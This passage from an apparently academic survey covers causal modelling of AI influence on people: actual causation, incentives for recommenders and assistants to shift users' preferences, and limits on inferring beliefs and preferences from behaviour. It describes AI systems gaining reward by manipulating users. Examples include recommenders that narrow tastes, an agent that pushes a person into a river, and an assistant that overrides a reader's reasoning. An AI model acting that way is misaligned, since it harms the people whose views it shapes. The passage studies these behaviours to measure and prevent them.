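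The values of the new variables also matter. A modeller might replace MP and FP with one variable for who persuaded her, the assistant or the friend. She signs in either case, so changing the message in this model can't stop her from signing, and the message is no longer a cause. Halpern and Hitchcock trace the error to allowing only two values, when both advisers or neither might have persuaded her. A model may also need more values for the advice itself. Their example is soldiers who obey a major over a sergeant when the two officers' orders conflict. If each officer can only order a march or say nothing, the model can't represent a conflict. Similarly, to represent a reader who would side with the assistant against her friend, a model must allow each of them to advise against signing as well as for it.

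Redefining a variable can also change what counts as a cause. Halpern uses opinion polling to retell a case from the philosopher Ned Hall. Alice reports that Betty prefers the Democrats, and David reports the same about Edward. A clerk copies Alice's report into Betty's record and David's into Edward's, so David's report has no effect on Betty's record. If we replace Alice's report with a variable for whether Betty and Edward have the same preference, we can still work out Betty's preference from this variable and David's report, but David's report becomes a cause of Betty's record.

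Hall calls this result "plainly silly". Halpern disagrees because the new model fits a different story, in which the pollsters never reached Betty but asked someone who knew only that she and Edward agree. The clerk would then have needed David's report to fill in Betty's record. The choice between the models depends on how the information reached the clerk, which can't be determined from the recorded values because they are the same in both stories. Similarly, if a platform stored a reader's opinion as "same as her partner's", its model would make the partner's opinion a cause of hers even if they had never discussed politics.

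### Verdicts that keep changing

If adding two variables can turn a cause into a non-cause, adding more might turn it back into a cause. Without any restriction this is easy, since a modeller can add a new route from the friend's advice to the signature. Halpern therefore considers only **conservative extensions**, which add variables without changing any relation between the old ones, so any setting of the old variables produces the same results as before. The model with MP and FP is a conservative extension of the one with only M, F and Y.

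Halpern proves that a conservative extension preserves every causal statement that mentions only old variables, so it can't change the total effect of the message on signing, the divergence, or the but-for verdict. But the Halpern–Pearl definition allows contingencies on any variable in the model, so each added variable creates new contingencies in step 2 and new checks in step 3. Halpern shows that the Halpern–Pearl verdict can alternate forever between "cause" and "not a cause" as variables are added.

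His construction uses abstract variables, but we can give it a (contrived) story. The reader got the one-sided message and signed.

| Variables in the model | When she signs | Is the message a cause? |
|---|---|---|
| M, Y | Always | No |
| M, X, Y | If M = 1 or X = 1 | Yes |
| M, X, Z, Y | If M = 1 and X = Z, or if M = 0 and at least one of X and Z is 1 | No |

In the first model, she signs whichever message she gets. The second model adds a variable X, which is 1 if she had already decided to sign and 0 if she hadn't. She had already decided, so X is 1 and she still signs after either message. But the second model also lets us consider the contingency X = 0, in which she signs only if she gets the one-sided message, so the message is a cause of her signing.

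The third model adds Z, which is 1 if she remembers her decision. Normally Z equals X. If they differ when the one-sided message arrives, she becomes confused and doesn't sign. The message matters only in a contingency where X and Z are both 0. In step 3, we can return one of them to its actual value of 1 while the other stays at 0. The mismatch stops her from signing despite the message, so the message is no longer a cause. Adding a second pair of variables like X and Z can repeat the two changes, and so can adding a third pair.

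Experiments on the message and the signature alone couldn't rule out any of these models. Halpern finds the result "somewhat disconcerting" but doesn't think it matters much in practice, because the changes from "no" to "yes" depend on new variables taking abnormal values.

An example from Hitchcock shows why normality matters. An assassin decides not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard, who doesn't know this, adds an antidote, and the intended victim survives. Most people deny that the antidote caused the survival. The victim survives if there is no poison or there is an antidote, the same "or" as in the simple model of the message and the friend. But under the contingency that the assassin did add the poison, survival depends on the antidote, so the antidote counts as a cause under the four steps.

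The extended definition ranks possible states of the model by how normal they are. A contingency counts only if the world without the event is at least as normal as the actual one. Poisoning coffee is abnormal, so the antidote is no longer a cause. (One can get the same result by adding a variable for whether the antidote neutralised any poison.)

Halpern then assumes that the extension doesn't change how the old variables' values rank against what actually happened, and that it is abnormal for a new variable to take a value other than the one its equation gives. Under these assumptions, conservative additions can't turn a single event from a non-cause into a cause. A cause can still become a non-cause, as the friend's advice did, but it can't change back.

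Two events that count as a cause only together are an exception. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote. At first, one scanner's record is a cause of the candidate's victory by itself, so the pair fails step 4. Adding a variable stops the single record from being a cause, which makes the pair a cause. Adding another variable stops the pair from being a cause. Halpern proves that a pair still cannot go from being a cause to not being one and then become a cause again.

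He admits that the assumption about new variables is strong, because it treats whatever values they actually took as normal. This seems reasonable for a variable like oxygen in a room, which people leave out of explanations because it is nearly always there. It is less convincing for X, because most readers have not decided to sign a petition before an assistant mentions it. X = 0 is therefore normal, and a modeller who learns about X may be right to start calling the message a cause.

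The modeller also chooses the ranking. Halpern and Hitchcock list several meanings of "normal", including what is statistically common and what people are obliged to do. If an assistant sends nearly everyone one-sided messages, a neutral message is statistically abnormal, so under a statistical ranking the one-sided message can't be a cause of anyone's signature. An assistant could then escape responsibility for its influence by influencing everybody. If "normal" instead means what the assistant ought to do, the message can count as a cause again.

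Halpern and Hitchcock raised the question of alternating verdicts before Halpern proved his theorem. Their intuition was that new variables don't affect actual causation unless they create a new directed path, so adding a stage to an existing path, such as a brush fire between a lightning strike and a forest fire, should change nothing. In the petition case, the three-variable model has one path from the message to the signature and one from the friend to the signature. Adding MP and FP creates a third, from the message through MP and FP to the signature, because the message prevents the friend from persuading her.

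They offered this as an intuition and called for a mathematical treatment. Halpern's construction fits the intuition, since both X and Z add new paths. It suggests that someone refining a model of a person can probably add a variable safely if it only adds detail to an existing path, but should recheck every verdict about actual causes if the variable lets one influence block another.

### Incentives to change a state

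The same choice of variables affects whether an AI seems to have a reason to influence someone. Carey and colleagues define a control incentive for a system that makes one decision to maximise its expected reward. Suppose a human state took the value that a different decision would have given it, while the actual decision kept its other effects. The system has a control incentive on that state if, under every optimal policy, this change would alter the expected reward in some situation. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls this an "instrumental control incentive" and illustrates it with a recommender, by considering how often a user would click on today's posts if she had the opinions that other posts would have given her.

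Carey and colleagues prove that an incentive to control a state is possible if and only if the graph has a directed path from the AI's decision through that state to the AI's reward. If the news assistant earns a reward for each signature, the reader's belief and preference meet this condition. The length of her commute may also affect whether she signs, but it doesn't meet the condition because the assistant can't change it.

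The test shows only that an incentive is possible, because the effects along a path may be zero or too weak to matter. The absence of a path rules out an incentive, but only in the graph the modeller drew. Suppose the recommender that changes slant but not total interest is rewarded for time on the site. In the left–right description, one path runs through interest in left-wing items and another through interest in right-wing items, so the test flags both. In the description by total interest and slant, it flags neither variable. A designer using the second graph could conclude that the recommender has no incentive to affect anyone's political interests. That conclusion is correct for total interest and slant, but it doesn't carry over to interest in left-wing or right-wing items.

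Farquhar and colleagues train an AI to ignore its effects through "delicate" states. The designer calculates the reward as if these states had developed as they would under some default behaviour. This removes every path from the action through these states to the reward, so by the path test the training gives the AI no incentive to control them.

In an example of the method, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A person blocks the short path, and the agent can either push him into the river for a reward of 10 or take the long path for a reward of 1. An ordinary agent pushes him. An agent trained by the method takes the long path, because it calculates its reward as if the person were still in the way. But if he falls into the river for some other reason, it takes the short path. The method removes the agent's incentive to change the delicate state, here the person's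 position, but the agent can still benefit when that state changes anyway.

Which effects the agent learns to ignore depends on the variables in the designer's model. In the first section's petition example, the total effect of the one-sided message was 0.22, and the part through belief alone was 0.15. If the designer marks preference as delicate, the assistant gets credit for 0.15. If her model has no variable for preference, she cannot mark it, and the assistant gets credit for the full 0.22. If she uses one delicate variable for belief and preference together, the assistant gets no credit. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that defining the variables is difficult in real settings, where "it is unclear how to carve up reality".

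### A recommender that ignores preferences

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in the simulation from the first section, which comes from earlier work by Krueger and colleagues. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article, and users grow more interested in whatever they see. At each step, the program draws a sample of users, and the recommender shows each of them an article. Users who click become more loyal, so they appear more often in later samples.

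Each recommender learns to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful recommenders replace the least successful. This selection creates the incentive, because a recommender that attracts predictable users and makes their tastes more predictable gets more clicks and is more likely to survive. Farquhar and colleagues changed the score used for selection. They treated preferences, but not loyalty, as delicate, reasoning that a recommender may fairly win loyalty through good service.

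They tried three ways of filling in how preferences would have developed by default:

- preferences stay as they were at the start;
- preferences develop as they would under a recommender that picks articles at random;
- each user's favourite type of article becomes slightly more popular with her at every step.

The simulation ran for 2,000 steps with 100 random seeds. All three versions slowed the drift in preferences compared with ordinary training, and the one based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. The recommenders' accuracy stayed about the same. Loyalty drifted about as fast as before, which is what the designers wanted, since the method left the incentive to affect loyalty in place.

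Krueger and colleagues' remedy moves recommenders between separate groups of users. At first it slowed the drift by slowing learning, but the recommenders eventually became more accurate and caused more drift. Accuracy itself changes preferences in this simulation, because an accurate recommender keeps showing people the topics they already like.

The new method therefore slowed the drift without stopping it, and even random articles caused some. A recommender can change people without having an incentive to, so Farquhar and colleagues say their method is safe only if the delicate state is **stable**, meaning that influence without an incentive behind it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since they already withstand pressure from many sides, but they also say stability is hard to prove. The users in their simulation are not stable in this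 sense.

Leaving loyalty out of the delicate states has a downside that the measure of preference drift doesn't capture. If users with narrow tastes get better recommendations, they become more loyal and make up more of the active audience. The average taste of that audience can then narrow even if no individual's preferences change. A designer who cares about the whole audience would need a variable for its average taste, and would have to decide whether to treat that variable as delicate too.

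Two later proposals from the second section consider the change in a person as well as the AI's incentive to cause it. Carroll, Foote and colleagues use a comparison with inaction, which also covers drift that the AI had no incentive to cause. *Constructive Alignment* proposes a cap on preference shifts, which could limit the drift that remained in the simulation. But like the auditor's limit of 1.5 points, such a cap can give different results depending on whether the variables are left- and right-wing interest or total interest and slant.

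## Can beliefs, preferences and attention be told apart from behaviour?

Suppose the petition reader signs if her belief that the charge would work, multiplied by the value she puts on less traffic, is at least 4, which is what signing costs her in time and trouble. She doesn't sign before the assistant's message, and she does sign after it. At least three accounts fit this behaviour:

| What the message changed | Before | After |
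|---|---|---|
| Her belief | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.5 × 10 = 5 |
| Her preference | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | 0.3 × 16.7 = 5 |
| Her attention | 0.3 × 16.7 = 5, but she hasn't noticed the petition | 0.3 × 16.7 = 5, and she has noticed it |

In the attention account, she had always cared enough about traffic to sign but didn't know there was a petition. Mixed accounts also fit, such as a belief of 0.4 and a value of 12.

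The total effect of the message on signing is 1 in all three rows. The effect through belief is 1 in the top row and 0 in the other two. So we can't tell from her behaviour whether the assistant informed her, changed what she wants or pointed out an option. Making signing more laborious after the message doesn't help, because she still signs at effort levels up to 5 whichever account is true. Her belief and her value are **unidentifiable** from such data, meaning that no amount of data of this kind determines them without further assumptions.

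### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists study this problem as **inverse reinforcement learning**, which means inferring the reward function behind a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state. Ordinary reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to a good policy. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why the reward function may not be unique.

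**Representational unidentifiability** arises because different reward functions can represent the same preferences. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying every reward by the same positive number, never changes which action is best. A reward function that is the same everywhere also fits any behaviour, because it makes all actions equally good. Amin and Singh compare the choice of scale to counting in dollars or cents, and they settle it by setting the lowest reward to 0 and the highest to 1.

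The choice of scale matters more when measuring a change in preferences. Suppose the reader gives the present traffic a value of 0, a new bus lane 5 and quiet streets 10, and the message raises the value of quiet streets to 20. On the fixed scale, her values go from 0, 0.5 and 1 to 0, 0.25 and 1. Halving the value of the bus lane and leaving quiet streets at 10 would produce the same change. Her choices can therefore show that quiet streets gained value relative to the bus lane, but not which of the two values changed.

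**Experimental unidentifiability** arises when one environment gives too little information. In one of Amin and Singh's examples, an agent in a maze always takes a shortest path to square x. This could mean that only x is rewarding, or that square y, which lies on the way, is rewarding too. Moving the walls can show which is true. If the agent goes to y whenever x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, we learn that y is rewarding and roughly how it compares with x.

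An experimenter who could build any environment could recover the whole reward function, up to the choice of scale:

1. Offer the agent choices between pairs of states until the best and the worst state are clear.
2. For each remaining state, offer a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst.
3. Adjust the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the reader is indifferent between the bus lane and a 50% chance of quiet streets (with the present traffic otherwise), the bus lane is worth 0.5.

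Inferring rewards from behaviour across varied environments takes surprisingly few experiments, because each one can test many states at once and halve the remaining uncertainty. With only one environment, the errors are large. In simulated mazes where the highest reward was 10, the best method restricted to a single maze got at least one square's reward wrong by more than 5.

The same approach could separate the belief account of the petition from the preference account. One could offer the reader a scheme that is certain to reduce traffic, at a cost of 12. She will decline if less traffic is worth 10 to her and accept if it is worth 16.7. Showing the bare petition to similar readers who never got the message could test the attention account.

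The offer works only if she believes the scheme is certain to succeed and then does what is best for her. Amin and Singh assume the equivalent of both. Their agent always acts optimally in an environment whose workings the experimenter knows, so it has no false beliefs for the experimenter to discover. Human readers can have false beliefs, and these are part of what we are trying to find out.

### Separating what people want from how they reason

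Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop the assumption that people act optimally. They describe a person by a reward function and a **planner**, which contains all of the person's rationality and biases and turns the reward function into a policy. To favour the observer, they assume that she already knows the person's whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise.

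Even so, any reward function is possible. The proof takes one line: for any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. For a reader who signs every petition against traffic, the candidates include these:

| Planner | Reward | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Produces this behaviour whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing |
| Picks the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 otherwise | She wants to do exactly what she does |
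| Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 otherwise | She always does what she likes least |
| The reverse of a human-like planner | More traffic | She wants more traffic and reliably works against it |
| Human-like, with ordinary biases | Less traffic | She wants less traffic |

An AI that acts on the wrong row can do a lot of damage. A policy's **regret** is how much less reward it earns than the best possible policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever the AI does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest possible regret. Suppose an assistant can support or oppose the petition, and the reader gets 1 if it does what she wants and −1 if it doesn't. Supporting the petition risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin lowers the worst case to 1, and no other policy does better.

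Few people would take the first four rows of the table seriously, and one might defend the last row as the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it probably isn't. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Their argument has five steps:

1. Given any pair that fits, a program can compute the person's policy by applying the planner to the reward.
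2. Given the policy, a few more lines of code produce any of the first three rows.
3. Those rows are therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest pair that fits.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so the reader who wants more traffic is about as simple as the one who wants less.
5. A human-like pair has to specify people's biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, and they seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The human-like pair is therefore probably longer than the first three rows.

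The first four steps amount to a proof for any programming language in which the extra lines are short, but the fifth is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about what is rational, both across cultures and with their own earlier judgements. They also cite the long failure to find a simple rule for inferring what people want. But step 4 alone is enough to show that we can't use simplicity to determine whether the reader is for or against traffic.

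People still judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these **normative assumptions**, and argue that an AI needs some too, because it can't learn them from observation alone. Their result therefore doesn't rule out inferring what someone wants, but anyone who claims to have done so should state the assumptions they used.

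Ruling out the absurd rows would still leave more ordinary disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person who behaves rationally until an AI manipulates her, and who then acts as if she were maximising a different reward. Three descriptions fit:

- She is rational throughout, but what she wants is different once the AI has manipulated her.
- The AI overrode her reasoning, and by coincidence her new behaviour is exactly what serves her new wants.
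- She wants what she always wanted, and the AI makes her act against it.

If a reader starts signing petitions after months of one-sided messages from an assistant, her behaviour excludes only the description in which she is rational throughout and her wants stay the same. Her signatures alone don't show whether the assistant changed her preferences or led her to act against them. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI overrides a person's reward function if it puts her in a situation where her behaviour has high regret by that function. One must choose a planner and a reward before applying this test. The test also has no natural zero, as they point out, so an assistant that could make an imperfect reader perfectly rational but doesn't would count as overriding her.

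An observer can also be wrong about both someone's beliefs and preferences and still predict the action correctly. In another of their examples, Alice has a strong poker hand and must call or fold. Bob could beat her only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want his money and believe from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe from his confidence that he has the better hand. An observer who mistakes one case for the other will still predict that she calls.

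### Noisy choices and slightly wrong models

Researchers usually assume something between perfect rationality and no rationality at all. The most common choice is the **Boltzmann-rational** model, in which people take better actions more often but sometimes take worse ones. If signing is better than not signing by an amount d, the model gives

```
Pr(sign) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × d))
```

where β is higher for people who choose more consistently. Suppose a reader signs petitions like this one 73% of the time, which fits β = 1 and d = 1. After the message she signs 88% of the time. This fits d = 2, so she may want to sign more strongly. It fits β = 2 equally well, so she may want it no more than before and choose with less wavering.

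Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly what behaviour cannot reveal about an agent's preferences under the standard models. A Boltzmann-rational agent makes small mistakes more often than large ones, so its behaviour reveals how it ranks every policy, whereas an optimal agent's behaviour reveals only what it considers best. The inferred ranking is correct even if the researcher assumes the wrong value of β, which sets how noisy the agent's choices are. In the petition example, we could learn that the reader prefers signing to not signing, but not that the message doubled the strength of her preference.

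This result holds only if the inferred reward is used in the environment where the researcher learned it. In the petition example, suppose two readers both believe the charge has a 30% chance of working. The first gets 16.7 from signing if the charge works and nothing if it fails, so signing is worth 0.3 × 16.7, or about 5. The second dislikes the council and gets 7.1 from signing if the charge fails and nothing if it works, so signing is worth 0.7 × 7.1, which is also about 5. Both sign. If the assistant then convinces them that the chance is 50%, the value of signing rises to 8.3 for the first reader and falls to 3.6 for the second, who no longer signs. A researcher who had observed them only when they believed the chance was 30% could not have predicted whether a given reader would keep signing.

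Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. If the probabilities of an action's results change at all, two reward functions that fit the old behaviour can differ in the new environment by as much as the distance measure they use allows. The same is true if the person, or the AI using the inferred reward, starts to discount future rewards at a different rate.

They also ask how wrong a model of behaviour can be before the inferred reward goes wrong:

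- The model of a perfectly optimal agent tolerates no error at all.
- The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates a wrong β. If we only need to know which policies are best for the person, it also works for anyone who takes the best actions most often and every action sometimes.
- None of the standard models is guaranteed to survive an error about the odds or the discount rate, however small.

People act on the odds they believe in, so a researcher who is slightly wrong about a reader's beliefs may be very wrong about the reader's preferences.

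These are worst cases, though. If a reader cares only about less traffic, taking her belief to be 0.31 when it is 0.30 changes her inferred value only slightly, from 16.7 to 16.1. Skalse and Abate prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour, and note that the trouble there comes from people who are almost indifferent between all options, and that such people may be rare. They also cite experiments where more accurate models of human behaviour reduced the errors. Better psychological models therefore help, but they can't guarantee accurate inferences unless they are exactly right in the respects that matter.

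### Changes of mind without any influence

Discounting is a particular concern because people don't seem to discount the way most of these models assume. Under exponential discounting, each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by the same factor. Studies of human choice support hyperbolic discounting, where the weight falls steeply at first and then more slowly. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the difference with a gym membership. Buying it gives a reward of −1, exercising gives −16, enjoying the benefits gives 30, and going home at any point gives 0. An immediate reward counts in full, a reward one step away counts half, and a reward two steps away counts a third.

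Before the agent buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so it beats going home. Afterwards, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. The agent has changed its mind although its reward function stayed the same and nobody tried to influence it. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never produces such reversals, so if a fitness assistant had sent the agent a message in between, an observer who assumed exponential discounting might well have attributed the reversal to the message.

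Hyperbolic discounters with the same reward function can also behave differently, depending on how they deal with their own inconsistency. A *resolute* agent sticks to its original plan, so it buys the membership and exercises. A *naïve* agent buys the membership because it expects to follow the plan, but then goes home instead of exercising. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that it wouldn't exercise, so it never buys the membership.

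Skalse and Abate show that, in nearly all environments, the behaviour of agents such as hyperbolic discounters leaves their reward too uncertain to work out the best policy under a different kind of discounting, if the two kinds treat a one-step delay differently. An assistant trying to help a hyperbolic discounter act on consistent long-term preferences could therefore observe that person indefinitely and still not know what to recommend.

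### Expectations and attention in economics

Economists met the same problem in data on purchases and careers. Manski (2004) observes in *Measuring Expectations* that choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, and that researchers commonly get around this by assuming particular expectations. Their conclusions about what caused a change in behaviour then depend on that assumption. If an analyst assumes that readers always know the true chance that the charge will work, and this chance is the same before and after the message, the message can't have changed their beliefs. The analyst then has to attribute a reader's signature to a change in her preference or attention.

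Attention is a further unknown. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, notes that standard choice data don't separate what people value from what they perceive. Revealed preference, the usual method of inferring preferences, assumes that whatever a person chooses is better for her than everything else on offer. That inference fails if she overlooked some of the options.

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, show that choices can sometimes reveal both preference and attention. In their model, a person picks the best of the options she notices, and taking away an option that she hadn't noticed doesn't change which others she notices. Suppose a website lets our reader sign the petition, write to her councillor or do nothing, and she signs. When the site removes the page about writing to councillors, she does nothing. Three things follow:

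1. She must have noticed the option of writing, because removing an unnoticed option would have changed nothing.
2. She chose to sign when she could have written, so she prefers signing to writing.
3. If doing nothing is an option people always have in mind, she also prefers signing to doing nothing. She must therefore have overlooked the petition on the shorter site, perhaps because the only link to it was on the page that the site removed.

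The method works only when choices are inconsistent in this way. If the reader's choices had been consistent in the ordinary sense, we could have inferred nothing about her preferences under this model, because she might never have noticed the options she didn't choose. The assumption about unnoticed options is easier to accept for a fixed website than for an assistant that writes a new message each time and can direct her attention anywhere. Masatlioglu and colleagues also show that a judgement about what is good for someone can seem compelling and still be wrong if it ignores how she chooses.

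### Evidence beyond choices

Manski proposes asking people to state their expectations as probabilities, so that researchers no longer have to assume them. Caplin describes this as one example of engineering new kinds of data, which economists need because many modern theories of choice make the same predictions about ordinary choices. In the opening case, if a reader reported a probability of 30% before the message and 50% after it, the change would support the belief account.

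But reporting a belief is also behaviour, and it has its own causes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 240 people each completed 30 tasks with an AI's help. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported, on a scale from 0 to 100, how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases, the report didn't change. On average, reports moved about half as far as a Bayesian benchmark, but those that changed nearly matched it. People who repeated their previous answer may not have changed their minds, may have changed them too little to bother reporting, or may have rounded to a convenient number. Biswas and colleagues say the reports can't show which of these happened.

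Rounding matters most for someone close to a decision. Suppose a reader values less traffic at 12.5. Signing is worth 3.75 to her at a belief of 0.30 and 4.1 at 0.33, so a rise of three percentage points is enough to make her sign. If she rounds to the nearest ten, she reports 30% both times. A researcher who treated her reports as exact would wrongly rule out a change in belief as the reason she signed.

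One can also train a model on cases where the true mental states are known and then apply it to people. The navigation study in the second section did the training step, using simulated agents whose beliefs and preferences its designers had set. Such a model learns the designers' rules for turning beliefs and preferences into actions, so it will misread people who follow other rules. With human participants, an experimenter can pay them for points in a game, assume that they want the points, and learn how they plan. She can then infer what they want in other settings if they plan the same way there. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps but, according to Skalse and Abate, ran into significant practical difficulties.

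The most direct option is to look inside the decision-maker. If Alice were a poker program, we could check whether it estimates its chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann add that this works only if the program's variables represent what their names suggest. If Alice were human, we would first have to establish which patterns in her brain represent Bob's hand. It would be easier to watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but this is the varied-environment method again, which assumes that she acts sensibly on what she knows.

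### What signatures alone can establish

A claim about the total effect on actions doesn't require distinguishing between belief, preference and attention. In the first section's example, the one-sided message raised the signature rate by 22 percentage points, from 20% to 42%, regardless of which of these it changed in readers.

Behaviour also sets a lower limit on the message's combined effect on attention, belief and preference. If the message can affect signing only through these three states, a reader in whom none of them changed would have acted the same way after either message. So at least 22% of readers must have changed in at least one of them. The data-processing inequality from the fourth section gives the same limit, because under this assumption signing is a coarse and noisy record of the three states together.

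The limits for a single state are much weaker. In that example, a reader signs exactly when she has both the belief and the preference. Everyone who signs therefore believes that the charge works, but any number of those who don't sign may believe it too. The share of believers could be anywhere from 20% to 100% after the neutral message and from 42% to 100% after the one-sided one. Compared with the neutral message, the one-sided message may have raised the share by as much as 80 points or lowered it by as much as 58, so we can't even tell from the signatures whether it made belief more or less common.

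Measuring belief narrows the range of possible effects on preference, but the range is still wide. With the first section's figures for belief, 40% and 70%, the share who want less traffic lies between 20% and 80% after the neutral message and between 42% and 72% after the one-sided one. The effect on preference could therefore be anywhere from −38 to +52 points. The first section's figure of +10 depended on assuming that belief and preference vary independently.

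Sometimes the limits are tight enough to be useful. If 95% of readers already believed after the neutral message that the charge works, at most 25% could have wanted less traffic (the 20% who signed and the 5% who didn't believe). After the one-sided message, at least 42% wanted less traffic, so the message must have raised that share by at least 17 points. But this assumes that every reader noticed the petition. If many overlooked it after the neutral message, the assistant could have produced the same figures without changing anyone's preferences.

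## Can an experiment change one mental state and leave the rest alone?

Suppose a perfectly accurate survey could measure what each reader attends to, believes and wants. Researchers could randomise the message and estimate its total effect on each of these states. They still couldn't tell how much of its effect on signing came through belief and how much through preference, because randomising the message doesn't show how belief affects signing.

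In one possible case, belief has no effect on signing. Of every 100 readers, 40 are committed greens who think the charge would work and sign after either message. Another 30 believe it would work only if they get the one-sided message, and the last 30 never believe it. Nobody in these two groups signs. The one-sided message raises belief from 40% to 70%, but the number of signatures stays at 40. After the neutral message, every believer signs and no non-believer does. A researcher who took this difference between believers and non-believers for the effect of belief would conclude that the one-sided message gains 30 signatures by changing beliefs and loses 30 in some other way, when the message actually changes nobody's decision to sign.

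To find out how belief affects signing, an experimenter would have to change belief in a way that affects signing only through belief. In *Reflections on Some Strategies for Causal Inference in Psychiatry*, the philosopher Woodward requires any intervention to change the outcome only through the variable that the experimenter manipulates. A **fat-handed** intervention breaks this condition because it also changes other causes of the outcome. If a traffic forecast convinces a reader that the charge would work but also makes her dwell on its benefits, we can't tell which change made her sign.

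### Why psychological interventions are fat-handed

An experimenter who wants to know whether feedback helps students learn can give feedback to some students and not to others. If she wants to know whether negative thoughts cause anxiety, she can't set the thoughts directly. She has to use a conversation, an exercise or a drug, and hope that it changes the thoughts without changing anything else that affects anxiety. Eronen (2020) argues in *Causal discovery and the problem of psychological interventions* that experiments on mental states face obstacles that experiments like the feedback one do not.

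The main obstacle is that psychological interventions typically change several variables at once. They are also soft, as defined in the third section, because they shift a state without fixing its value. According to Eronen, nobody knows how much we can learn about causes from such interventions. Later work citing Eronen gives the example of insomnia therapy, which often combines limits on sleep with attempts to change how people think. If patients then feel less anxious, either part could be responsible.

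Psychologists usually check only whether an intervention changed its target state, if they check at all. Measuring every relevant state before and after might still not show what changed. Eronen (2024), in *Causal complexity and psychological measurement*, argues that a measure is valid only if the state it is meant to measure causes the score, and that a single label may cover several states with different causes and effects. Patients with "impaired concentration", for example, may mean that their mind goes blank, that unwanted thoughts interrupt them, or that they drift off topic. A questionnaire that combines these into one score can't show which of them an intervention changed, or how many.

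Statistics can't settle the number either. Researchers use factor analysis to look for the smallest set of hidden quantities that would explain the correlations between answers, but different causal structures can produce the same correlations. For example, people who do well on one type of intelligence test tend to do well on others, which may reflect one general ability or several abilities that strengthen each other as a person develops. In the petition study, readers might report thinking more about the benefits of the charge because they weighed them or because a slogan stuck in their heads. Either would raise the score for attention, but only weighing the benefits might change what they believe.

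A third obstacle is holding other causes fixed within an individual. Eronen (2018), in *Causal Discovery and the Problem of Psychological Interventions*, an early version of the argument, says this seems realistic only for groups. Randomisation makes two groups alike on average, but it doesn't hold anything fixed within one reader. Even if an experimenter changed only belief, a small rise in signatures could mean that a few readers changed their behaviour or that many did so in opposite directions, as with the group figures in the fourth section. Repeated trials on one reader could in principle distinguish these cases, but once she has read a convincing forecast, the experimenter can't return her to her earlier state for a second trial.

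Eronen suggests, among other things, that psychologists look more for robust patterns that are not causal. Such patterns would help predict which readers will sign, but they wouldn't help explain how the assistant affected those readers.

### Would a clean change of belief still be persuasion?

Even a perfectly precise intervention on belief might not answer the question. The intervention do(B = 1) is *surgical*, meaning that it disconnects belief from its usual causes, including the person's evidence and reasoning. Campbell (2007), in *An interventionist approach to causation in psychology*, asks how reasons can be causes on an account that defines causes by interventions. Kaiserman (2018), in *Interventionism and mental surgery*, explains Campbell's concern that a surgical change to a psychological state would suspend the person's own reasoning. Campbell therefore thinks that the account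 needs amending before we apply it to psychology.

For the petition reader, a surgical intervention would amount to implanting the belief that the charge works, whatever she had read about it. She might be unable to say why she believed it. She might sign anyway, or she might notice that she couldn't defend her view and hold back. We would learn little from either reaction about a reader whom the assistant had convinced with a forecast.

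The forecast leaves her reasoning in place, but she may then infer from it that the council is competent, or that the charge will be high. An intervention that resembles ordinary persuasion is therefore likely to be fat-handed. A modeller can still write do(B = 1) to describe what an equation implies, but it is hard to find something an experimenter could do that corresponds to it.

### How one fact changes other beliefs

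Survey experiments show how much people infer from a single fact. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, extended a well-known study of why democracies rarely fight each other. They asked 3,080 Americans to read about a country that would have its first nuclear bomb within six months. A random half read that the country was a democracy, and the rest read that it was not. Participants then said whether they would support using force against it.

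The description was meant to change only people's belief about the country's form of government. To test whether it changed other beliefs too, Dafoe and colleagues asked about ten other features of the country as they had been ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and alliances. If it hadn't, the two groups would have given the same answers on average. In the basic version of the experiment, their answers differed on all ten features. People who read that the country was a democracy were more likely to think it was rich, mainly white and Christian, and allied with the United States.

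These inferences are reasonable, since democracies do tend to have such features. Dafoe and colleagues had predicted them by assuming that people know roughly how the world is and update their beliefs accordingly. They then tried three remedies:

| Remedy | What participants read | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract instruction | The situation is general and not about a specific country | Differences about as large as before |
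| Extra details | The country's alliances, trade and military strength | Smaller differences on these and related features, but still large ones on region, wealth, religion, race and oil |
| Natural experiment | A story in which luck decides the form of government | Much smaller differences on most features |

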